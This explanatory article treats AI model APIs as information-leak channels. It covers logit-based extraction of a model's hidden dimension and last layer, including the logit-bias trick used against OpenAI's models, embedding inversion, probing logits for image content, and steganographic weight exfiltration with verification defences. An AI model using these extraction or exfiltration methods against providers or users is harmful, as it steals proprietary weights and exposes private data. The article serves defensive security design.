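# Model outputs as information leaks: designing AI interfaces as controlled resources

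## What an AI interface returns and what can be learned from it

A language model is a program that takes some text and continues it. The companies that train the largest models mostly keep them on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the company's computers run the model and send back a response. The customer never gets the model itself, but every response depends on the model and is therefore evidence about it. A caller who collects enough responses can sometimes work out things the provider meant to keep private.

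An AI service's *output interface* is everything it sends back, including text, scores, metadata, errors and the timing of the reply. A *leakage channel* is any output that lets a caller infer something the provider did not mean to disclose.

### One request, followed to its response

*Create chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's API reference, includes an example request for a model to say hello in one sentence. The response contains a seven-word greeting and about twenty other fields, including the model's name, the time of creation, the reason generation stopped, and the number of tokens in the prompt (19) and the completion (10).

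The service first splits the request into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the *vocabulary*. It may also put a *system prompt* before the user's messages, containing instructions that the operator (the business that built the application) usually does not show to the user. The model then passes the whole sequence through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that training has fixed in those layers are the model's *parameters*, and the number and width of the layers make up its *architecture*. At the end of the sequence, the model produces a list of numbers called the *hidden vector* h, whose length is the *hidden dimension*.

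The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by h gives each token a raw score, called a *logit*, so the vector of logits is ℓ = Wh. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses an example with a hidden dimension of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257, which gives W about 38.6 million entries.

Logits can have any size and either sign, so the *softmax* function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

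pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ/τ)

Here τ is the *temperature*, a setting that many services let the caller choose. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.867 and the other two fall. The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, so at temperature 1 the three log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. They differ from one another by the same amounts as the logits do, so a caller who sees the log-probabilities knows the logits up to a shared additive constant.

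In the next step, *sampling*, the service draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again for the next token. It repeats this until the model reaches a stopping point or the answer reaches its length limit. The text consists of the drawn tokens joined together.

A caller can often see more than the generated text and influence how it is sampled. OpenAI documents an option to return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Returning only the K most likely is known as *top-K*. OpenAI also documents a *logit bias* setting, which lets the caller add a number between −100 and 100 to any token's logit before sampling. Support for these settings varies by model.

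How much an output reveals about the hidden vector h depends on where along this path the provider takes it. A sampled token is a single draw and loses most of the information in h, while the full set of probabilities keeps almost all of it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that h can be recovered from these probabilities up to a linear transformation.

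Many current models also generate lengthy reasoning before they answer. The full text of this reasoning is called the *reasoning trace*. Providers usually hide it, and some show a shortened version, the *reasoning summary*, instead. The model generates the trace through the same loop of logits and sampling as the answer. Even when the trace is hidden, the caller can see how long it was, because the usage record in the response includes the number of reasoning tokens.

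### What a provider may want to protect, and from whom

The parameters and the architecture are the obvious things to guard, because whoever holds them can run the model without paying for it. The model's abilities are a separate asset. A competitor can acquire much of the same skill without the parameters by training its own model on the answers, which is called *distillation*. Reasoning traces are also useful for distillation, and they may contain material that the provider deliberately removed from the answer. System prompts often belong to the operator, who may have spent months developing them. The model can also have memorised personal or copyrighted passages from its training text. Finally, one service handles requests from many customers on shared machines, and each customer expects the others to learn nothing about what it sent.

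*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they target a model's functionality, its training data or its prompts. These categories cover most of this list, but reasoning traces and other customers' data have no category of their own, so a designer who worked only from the survey's headings could miss both.

Most callers are customers who only want answers, but a competitor can hold the same kind of account and send requests that look much the same. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that computer scientists still use as a starting point, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of remotely accessed systems is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Passwords do little to stop such an intruder, because the account is valid.

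Researchers and auditors have good reasons to want more than the text a model returns. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes log-probabilities as one of the basic measurements evaluators rely on. An auditor checking whether a model behaves as its provider claims may need outputs that no ordinary customer should get. A provider that returns only text makes it harder for these people to catch its mistakes.

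A network eavesdropper sends no requests. Encryption hides the words of the messages but generally leaves their size and timing visible. Saltzer and Schroeder listed this as traffic analysis, in which an intruder observes only patterns of use and infers some of the content from them.

### How answers gave away whole models in 2016

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) was the first well-known demonstration that a model's ordinary answers can disclose the model itself. At the time, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company named BigML sold machine learning as a service. A business uploaded its data, the service trained a predictive model on it, and other people could query the model, sometimes for a fee per prediction. The services returned a label, such as "high risk", and a confidence value to many decimal places. Using such outputs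 to recover a model's parameters, or to build a working copy, is called *model extraction*.

Logistic regression is the simplest case. It is a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, and it takes d numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β)))

Anyone who knows p can reverse the squeeze by computing the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which equals the sum inside the brackets, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β. The caller chose the x values, so the only unknowns are the d weights and β, and each query gives one linear equation in them. A caller can therefore find all d+1 unknowns with d+1 suitable queries.

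Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, income and debt, both on some scale, and suppose its secret parameters are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −3 and β = 0.5. A caller who knows none of this sends three made-up applicants:

| Income, debt | Confidence returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.924142 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.075858 | −2.5 | w₂ + β = −2.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0.377541 | −0.5 | w₁ + w₂ + β = −0.5 |

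Subtracting the first equation from the third gives w₂ = −3. Subtracting the second from the third gives w₁ = 2, and β = 0.5 follows. The caller now knows all the model's parameters and can compute its confidence for any applicant without asking the lender. For an applicant at (2, 1), the sum is 4 − 3 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a confidence of 0.818. The three points are "suitable" as long as they do not lie on one straight line, since otherwise one of the equations could be derived from the other two.

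If the lender rounds the confidences to two decimals, they become 0.92, 0.08 and 0.38, and the same steps give w₁ ≈ 1.95, w₂ ≈ −2.93 and β ≈ 0.49. The copy is slightly off but would still be good enough for most purposes. If the lender returns only "approve" or "refuse", the caller can no longer set up the three equations, and infinitely many parameter settings fit the answers. The caller then needs many more queries to locate the boundary between the two labels. Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks still produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of the input space for a variety of model types, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

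When the scores were available, the researchers needed an average of 41 queries, and never more than 113, to copy each of their yes-or-no test models. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, that comes to a few cents. On Amazon's live service, they copied two models that they had trained in their own accounts, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. The cost did not depend on the amount of training data, so a business could spend heavily on a large dataset and still have the resulting model copied with a few dozen queries.

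The equations get harder to solve as models grow. Subtraction is not enough for a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, so researchers searched for parameters that reproduced the network's answers. With 11,125 queries, they produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

One of their experiments shows that model extraction can threaten the privacy of people in the training data as well as the provider's revenue. An earlier attack on a face-recognition model could rebuild a recognisable picture of someone in the training set, but it took about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted an approximate copy of the model with 41,216 queries, then rebuilt all 40 faces from the copy on their own machine, where the provider could neither see nor stop them.

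These older numbers do not carry over to present-day language models, which have far too many parameters for anyone to solve for in this way. However, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovers parts of such a model, the hidden dimension and the last layer, from logits.

### Older security rules for a service that has to answer

Decades before anyone sold model predictions, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protecting shared information, and cautioned that they work best as warnings, not absolute rules. Three of them are especially useful for AI interfaces, but all three need some adjustment because a model is useless if it refuses everyone, whereas a file server loses nothing by refusing strangers.

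*Least privilege* is the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Applied to an output interface, it means that a caller gets only the fields its task requires. A translation app needs text but not 20 log-probabilities per token, so sending them reveals extra information without helping the app. Other callers can use log-probabilities, which Google Cloud recommends for debugging and for spotting low-confidence answers in *GenerateContentResponse*, the reference page for its model responses. The rule therefore calls for different outputs for different callers. However, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More, No Less* that deployed language models almost never follow least privilege and that a single endpoint serves all users and requests. They propose limiting the computations available inside the model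 for a given request, because they argue that a filter on the output leaves the underlying ability in place. That is a fair criticism of filters, but providers would still need to decide which outputs to return, since a limited model still returns some.

Least privilege also has a limit, as the lender's case shows. The lender can stop returning confidence scores, but it must still return the decision, because the decision is the product.

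*Complete mediation* means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. The provider must therefore know who is behind each request and apply the same check on every route to the same information, including streamed and unstreamed responses, batch jobs, error messages, and old API versions still in use. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) applies the principle to machine learning and concludes that access control has to cover a model's predictions as well as the model.

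Checking requests one at a time is not enough, however, because each of the three queries in the table would pass any sensible check on its own. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of this difficulty but concentrated on direct access to stored data. They only mentioned the case of someone who asks a database for the average of numbers that he may not read individually. A model interface gives only this kind of indirect access, so whoever guards it has to keep track of what each caller has already received.

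*Open design* holds that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. A provider should therefore assume callers know which scores it rounds and where its limits lie, and ask whether the protection still holds. It need not publish the model's parameters, which are what it is protecting. According to Papernot, hiding a model behind queries provides only limited security because an insider may leak it and callers can build a substitute from its predictions. In 2016 Amazon had only partly documented its model type, and Tramèr and colleagues worked it out from the service's answers. Parameters also make poor keys because a company can replace a stolen password in a minute but must train a new model to replace a stolen one.

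The fourth idea, the *covert channel*, comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Even with files and messages closed off, the program could send a signal by varying how heavily it loads the computer, and the owner could read that signal from the machine's performance. This is a covert channel because it was not intended to transfer information at all. The bill for using the program, by contrast, is a legitimate output because the owner must get a copy, but the program can still encode data in the amounts.

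Lampson was mainly concerned with protecting the customer from the service, while an AI provider needs to protect the service from the customer. He mentioned this second problem, since the service may be a proprietary program, but set it aside. He also assumed a deliberate sender, whereas no one encodes a message when the length of a response reveals something about a hidden reasoning trace. Such an accidental leak outside the content of the response is usually called a *side channel*. The mechanics are the same, though, and his example of the bill applies almost unchanged. A provider that charges for reasoning tokens has to report how many there were, and that number depends on text the caller is not supposed to see.

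Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. Closing covert channels completely meant making the program's outward behaviour follow a pattern the customer had fixed in advance, if necessary by slowing the program down. According to a summary in Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing these channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for anyone willing to accept some leakage: putting an upper bound on how much each channel can carry.

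## Listing every output and estimating how much it can carry

The designer of an output interface should start by listing everything a caller can observe. Some outputs are easy to miss because the model is only one of several systems that contribute to a response. A safety filter may replace the answer with a refusal, the billing system adds token counts, and a web server adds headers. The provider's documentation is a reasonable first draft of the list. The designer should then record real responses on the caller's side, including failed ones, and add whatever the documentation leaves out.

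The text and any log-probabilities go at the top of the list. Some services also return *embeddings*, fixed-length lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the prompt token count includes a hidden system prompt, a caller can subtract the length of their own message to learn how long the system prompt is. Callers can use a version identifier to see when the provider has changed the model. Refusals and errors can differ depending on which filter stopped the request, and an error about excessive length can also reveal that there is hidden text.

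Some services give the client *opaque state*, meaning data that the client stores and sends back but cannot read, such as an encrypted reasoning trace. The client can still see the size of this data. The list should also include timing, since the wait before the first token and the gaps between tokens may depend on hidden reasoning or on other customers' requests. It should also include behaviours that don't appear in any output field, such as whether the same request gets the same answer twice.

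Next to each entry, the designer should note what the output depends on besides the caller's request. A field that doesn't depend on anything secret needs no further attention.

### The most that a response can disclose

A response cannot disclose more bits about a secret than the response can vary in. If a service can return N distinguishable responses to a request, one response carries at most log₂ N bits. With S for the secret and R for the response, information theory puts it this way:

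I(S; R) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂ N

H(R) is the *entropy* of the response, its uncertainty in bits before it arrives. I(S; R) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which the response reduces uncertainty about the secret. After n responses, the limit is n log₂ N, even if the caller chooses each request based on earlier responses.

The lender in the previous section returned confidences to six decimals, which allows 1,000,001 values and so at most 19.9 bits per response. Rounding to two decimals leaves 101 values, or at most 6.7 bits. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" gives at most one bit. Three queries therefore yield at most 60, 20 or 3 bits respectively, and 3 bits are too few to determine three parameters.

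The same calculation works for a language model. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the sizes in its last five rows are only examples.

| Output | How it can vary | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | 100,000 possible tokens | 17 |
| Twenty log-probabilities with their tokens | 20 tokens at 16.6 bits, 20 scores at 32 bits | about 1,000 |
| All the logits at one position | 100,000 scores at 16 bits | 1.6 million |
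| An embedding | 1,536 numbers at 32 bits | 49,000 |
| A token count | 0 to 131,071 | 17 |
| An error code | 30 possible codes | 5 |
| The waiting time | up to 10 seconds, to the millisecond | 13 |
| An encrypted block | 10,000 bytes | 80,000 |

These capacities help decide which outputs to examine first. For example, an interface that returns every logit has about 100,000 times the capacity of one that returns only the token. But capacity is not an estimate of how much actually leaks, and it can make an output seem more or less risky than it is.

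Actual leakage is usually far below capacity. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, the model will almost always answer "Paris", and a response that the caller could have predicted discloses almost nothing. Large outputs are also redundant. The small model in the previous section has 50,257 logits, which take up about 804,000 bits at 16 bits each, but it computes all of them from the 768 numbers in its hidden vector. Anyone who already knows the last layer learns at most 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits from the logits. The same redundancy lets a caller who does not know the last layer recover it from enough logits. The encrypted block also leaks far less than its capacity, because a caller without the key can use only its length.

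An output with a small capacity can still leak a small secret. Eight tokens can carry a 128-bit encryption key, and a single bit can reveal whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. A RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model's design and training, notes that they can leak through conversations or a visible screen. Limiting volume to any sensible level would not prevent those leaks.

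To find out how much an output really discloses, someone has to try to extract something from it.

### What token scores disclosed about a picture

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, did this for models that take images as well as text. They showed a model an image, asked whether it contained a certain object, and told it to reply in one word. That word carries one bit. They wanted to know whether the scores behind it also revealed anything they hadn't asked about.

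The researchers used three open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They showed the models 2,400 computer-generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and a standard collection of everyday photographs. They also made blurred and noisy copies. For each question, they saved the numbers inside every layer and the logits for the first word of the answer. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict one fact about the image from the saved numbers, and tested them on images the probes had not seen.

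Probes on the best internal layer could predict almost everything about the scene, but the two logits for "yes" and "no" revealed very little about the objects. From those two logits, the probe for Qwen named the colour of the object in question correctly 14% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. With 30 to 40 logits, it reached 84%, almost the same as the 85% from the model's internals. The figures for LLaVA and Llama were 78% and 60%.

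Many of the questions mentioned the colour ("is there a blue sphere?"), so some of what the probes recovered came from the question itself. But they also recovered colours, sizes and materials that the question had left out, though less accurately. For the photographs, the researchers tested whether a probe could detect a person in the picture when the question was about something else. With several hundred logits, it was right 90% to 92% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

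An ordinary API does not give callers those numbers. The researchers had chosen one set of tokens and read the same tokens' logits for every image, whether or not they ranked highly for that image. They therefore also simulated a realistic interface that shows only the 20 highest scores for each response, and filled in every hidden score with the lowest visible one. The results were much weaker:

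| Fact about the image | Guessing | Best internal layer | Many logits | Top 20 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question | 12% | 78–85% | 78–85% | 36–56% |
| Whether a person is present | 50% | 93–94% | 90–92% | 58–62% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.0 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.8–0.9 | 1.5–1.6 |

The ranges cover the three models at the largest number of logits tested. The attack needs few training queries. In the top-20 setting, probes did better than chance after as few as 100 and improved little after about 5,000.

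Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that real APIs expose enough scores to recover the leaked information. That seems right for colour but overstated for the presence of a person. About half the photographs contain a person, so knowing whether one does is worth about one bit. A probe that is right with probability p recovers at least 1 − H(p) bits of it, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At 92% accuracy that is 0.6 bits, and at 58% it is 0.02 bits, from an output with a capacity of about 1,000 bits. These are minimum figures for one fact, since a better probe might extract more. A picture contains many such facts, so the figures don't measure how much the whole interface leaks.

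Someone who uploads a picture already knows what is in it, so the leak becomes a problem when the scores reach anyone else, for example when a company deletes its customers' photographs but keeps the scores in its logs.

### Embeddings as a copy of the text

Companies that use embeddings usually store them. A search system computes an embedding for each document, keeps it in a database, and looks for documents whose embeddings are close to that of the user's query. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026), many deployments rely on the assumption that this is private by construction because embeddings keep the meaning of a text but lose its wording.

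A 32-token passage contains at most about 530 bits, and the embedding in the table can hold 49,000, so it has room for the whole passage. That doesn't mean anyone could decode it. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recounts that early attacks recovered some of the words but not their order.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, went much further with Vec2Text, a method for reconstructing text from its embedding. An attacker who has obtained an embedding uses a trained model to guess the text, then computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the target. A second model uses the guess and the difference between the two embeddings to produce a corrected text, and the cycle repeats until the embeddings stop getting closer. In its best setting, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. It also recovered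 full names from clinical notes. Morris and colleagues concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as the raw text.

Later work has made the attack easier to mount and shown that its accuracy varies with the type of text. Vec2Text needs new training for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that doesn't, and that recovered the key content of texts from every embedding model tested. Elaasar and Lopes applied Vec2Text, with the per-model training, to newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related questions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, but only 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. Training took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

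These rates are well below 92%, but the two experiments used different texts and search settings, so the gap does not show that newer embeddings are safer. The 47.4% may also overstate how much the attacker recovered from the embedding, because health questions often start with the same few words and the study had no control in which the attacker guessed without the embedding.

Even the lower rates are far too high to treat embeddings as anonymous. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention periods that suit the original text, so a company that deletes a customer's messages should also delete the embeddings of those messages.

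### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights, the file that holds a model's parameters, are a very different kind of secret because they are so large. They also attract a different kind of attacker, one who has broken into the servers that run the model and can read the weights directly, but must still copy them elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that their size sets weights apart from emails or source code. If the provider caps the total data leaving its servers, an attacker might fail to get the weights out even with full control of those servers, and such a cap is relatively simple to enforce.

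According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the weights of leading models take up terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 17 bits per token, an attacker would need about 480 billion tokens of text to extract one terabyte. If the interface also returned 20 log-probabilities per token, the attacker would need 8 billion tokens, or 5 million with full logits. Receiving the 480 billion tokens of text at 100 tokens per second would take a single account about 150 years, but ten thousand such accounts less than six days.

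RAND's five security levels, which run from protection against amateurs (level 1) to protection against the most capable states (level 5), include caps on output. At level 3, one option lets staff run their own code on the weights in an environment whose total output per year stays below 1% of the weights' size. RAND's example of 400 kilobytes per hour comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a terabyte. At level 4, hardware limits the combined output of all connections to a figure such as 5% of the weights' size per year.

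Some of RAND's other example limits are much looser. RAND suggests that researchers could each receive 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts, and its level 5 lets up to 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network. Either limit would allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. Level 5 has to rely mainly on its rule that several people review every transfer.

An attacker may not need the whole file, either. Models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per parameter, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises providers to assume that an attacker needs at most a tenth of the file. A cap of 5% of the file would then let the attacker take at least half of what they need.

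For a large public service, ordinary traffic is the bigger difficulty. A limit of five per cent of a terabyte per year allows 137 megabytes a day, or about 34 million tokens of text at roughly 4 bytes per token. That might be enough for an internal tool. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, over 7,000 times that limit. Its normal responses could carry the whole file in about a day.

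This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different services. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connectivity makes them unsuitable for most other uses.

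Rinberg and colleagues reduce how much stolen data each token can hide, without changing the volume of traffic. Their attacker controls the server and encodes the weights in the word choices of normal-looking answers, a technique known as *steganography*. The defence works because sampling only looks random. The server generates its random numbers from a starting value, the *seed*, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

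The three tokens from the previous section have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. One common sampling method draws a number u between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if u is below 0.665, the second if u is between 0.665 and 0.910, and the third otherwise. If the seed gives u = 0.4, an honest server returns the first token. If a compromised server returns the second to leak a bit of the weights, a separate trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same seed and detect the mismatch. Different machines round numbers slightly differently, so an honest server might return either the first or the second token when u is almost exactly 0.665. The attacker can therefore hide data only when u is this close to a boundary, or in deviations rare enough to escape notice.

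The check takes less computation than generating the answer, because the trusted server already has the text and can process all its tokens in parallel. On Qwen3-30B, the largest model tested, it cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to below 0.5%, with false alarms in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Stealing the terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. That gives the provider time to notice the break-in by other means, and the model may have lost much of its value by the time the theft is complete.

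The protection works only if the attacker does not also control the trusted server. It also covers only departures from the model's normal sampling, so it does not stop a model from disclosing its weights as part of its intended behaviour, or customers from training their own models on normally sampled answers.

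## How token scores reveal a model's last layer

If a service returns enough token scores, a customer can recover some of the model's weights without breaking into the provider's servers. Two groups of researchers discovered this independently and published it in March 2024. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities described their method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) described almost the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Both groups targeted W, the matrix that turns the hidden vector h into logits.

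### Why the scores give away the model's width

The vocabulary size V is usually much larger than the hidden dimension d. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192. A full set of logits is therefore highly redundant, and this redundancy reveals d.

Suppose a very small model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and a caller sends it three prompts:

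| Token | Row of W | Logits 1, from h = (2, 1) | Logits 2, from h = (1, 3) | Logits 3, from h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Each token's logit is its row of W multiplied by h, so token C gets 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 in the first response. The caller sees only the logits, not W or the hidden vectors, but can see that the third response is twice the first minus the second for all four tokens. Every further response will also be a mixture of the first two, because any h with two numbers is a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3), and multiplying by W preserves the mixture. The caller can conclude that d is 2.

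The *rank* of a matrix of responses is the number of independent responses in it, meaning ones that are not mixtures of the others. The rank cannot exceed the hidden dimension, d, and with varied prompts it almost always reaches d after d responses. A caller can therefore find d by collecting responses until the rank stops rising.

Real scores contain small rounding errors, so no response is a perfect mixture of the others. The caller can handle this with a standard calculation, the *singular value decomposition*, which splits the matrix into independent patterns and measures the size of each one, called its *singular value*. For the three responses above, the singular values are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. If token A's last logit is returned as 3.01 instead of 3, the third value becomes about 0.003. This is still more than a thousand times smaller than the second, so the caller looks for the largest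 drop and counts the values before it.

The same responses also reveal most of W. If the caller makes the first two responses the columns of a matrix, its rows are (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). This matrix is a transformed copy of W, equal to WG, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The caller doesn't know G, but can see that C's row is the sum of A's and B's, as it is in W. The copy doesn't preserve lengths or angles. For example, the rows for A and B are at right angles in W but 45 degrees apart in the copy. With more than d responses, the singular value decomposition produces such a copy directly and more precisely.

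No number of queries can fully determine G, because a model whose earlier layers rotated every hidden vector and whose last layer undid the rotation would return exactly the same logits. In a model like the smallest LLaMA, W has 131 million entries and G has 16.8 million unknown ones. The copy still lets the caller fill in missing scores. If a new response gives A a logit of 5 and B a logit of 2, then C must have 7 and D must have 3.

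Services that show scores usually return log-probabilities, which hide the additive constant that a response's logits share. The caller can subtract each response's average from its scores and run the same calculation. This recovers W with its average row subtracted from every row, again up to an unknown G.

### How logit bias brought back the missing scores

Carlini and colleagues knew of no service that returned a score for every token. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the top five. This limit seems to protect the model well, because a caller needs scores for more than d tokens to measure the width and for all V tokens to copy the layer.

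But OpenAI and Google also let callers set a logit bias. Customers use it to ban words or limit an answer to a fixed set of options, and on its own it only changes the text. With both features, a caller could push any token into the top five and read its score.

Suppose the small model's service returns only the top two log-probabilities. In the first response, those belong to C and A. To learn about B, the caller adds 10 to its logit, which raises it from 1 to 11. The top two are now B, with a log-probability of −0.0005, and C, with −8.0005. B leads C by 8, so subtracting the added 10 shows that B's original logit is 2 below C's. C appears in the response to every such query, so the caller can repeat this for the other tokens and recover all the logits relative to C.

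Each query returns five scores, but one is needed for reference, so it yields four new ones. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each full response therefore takes 25,000 queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough responses for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would cost $512. OpenAI's service sometimes returned slightly different scores for identical requests, and allowing for that raised the estimate to $2,724.

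Carlini and colleagues also studied stricter interfaces. In one, the service returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1. In the example, lowering B's score by 1 raises C's probability from 0.610 to 0.644, and the caller can calculate B's probability from the size of that rise. In another, the service returns no scores. The caller can still raise a token's bias until that token becomes the answer, and the bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the top token's.

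| What the service offers besides text | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities and any logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability and a bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Logit bias only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the scores therefore slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. Removing logit bias is a much stronger defense. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full responses without logit bias, although Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits.

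### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the calculation on six open models whose dimensions they could check. For five of them, the measured width was within 1 of the true figure. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a nominal hidden dimension of 768 but measured 757, because about a dozen of its dimensions contribute so little that they are lost in rounding error at the model's default precision. The attack therefore measures the width a model effectively uses, which can be less than the width it was built with.

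With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five models that the company was selling on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

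OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo, and they agreed. They copied the last layers of only ada and babbage, using fewer than 20 million queries for ada and 40 million for babbage. To keep the other three models' weights secure, they estimated the cost of the attack but did not run it. The paper's abstract puts the cost for gpt-3.5-turbo at under $2,000, which fits the instruct version but not the chat version in the last row.

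To measure the error, the researchers chose the G that brought each copy as close as possible to the real layer. With that G, the typical difference per entry was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, matching the real weights against a randomly initialised model gave a difference of 0.02.

The scores also revealed how the models rescale the hidden vector, which most models do just before the last layer. LayerNorm, one of the two common methods, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. This removes one dimension, but a constant added afterwards usually hides the loss. If a caller subtracts the average response from all the others, the constant cancels out and the measured width drops by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop for both ada and babbage.

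According to their account of the disclosure, the researchers thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined log-probabilities with a logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

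The fix raised the price of the attack about tenfold. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped callers from combining log-probabilities with *echo*, a setting that repeats the prompt in the response. Callers could still use each feature separately. A designer who reviews features one at a time would have approved each one, so the review should also cover what a caller can learn from every pair of settings.

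Carlini and colleagues suggested several stronger measures. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would stop the attack while preserving one of the main uses of logit bias. It could also add a non-linear step to the last layer so that the scores no longer had low rank, but this would require a very large extra matrix. A smaller change is to disguise the layer's width. The researchers added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and fed them random noise, which made the model appear to have 1,024 dimensions without noticeably affecting its predictions. This hides the true width, but most of the layer an attacker copied would still be genuine.

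### The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues had no agreement with OpenAI and published their own estimate. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 full responses from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, and they took that range as an upper limit on the hidden dimension. They guessed the true dimension was 4,096.

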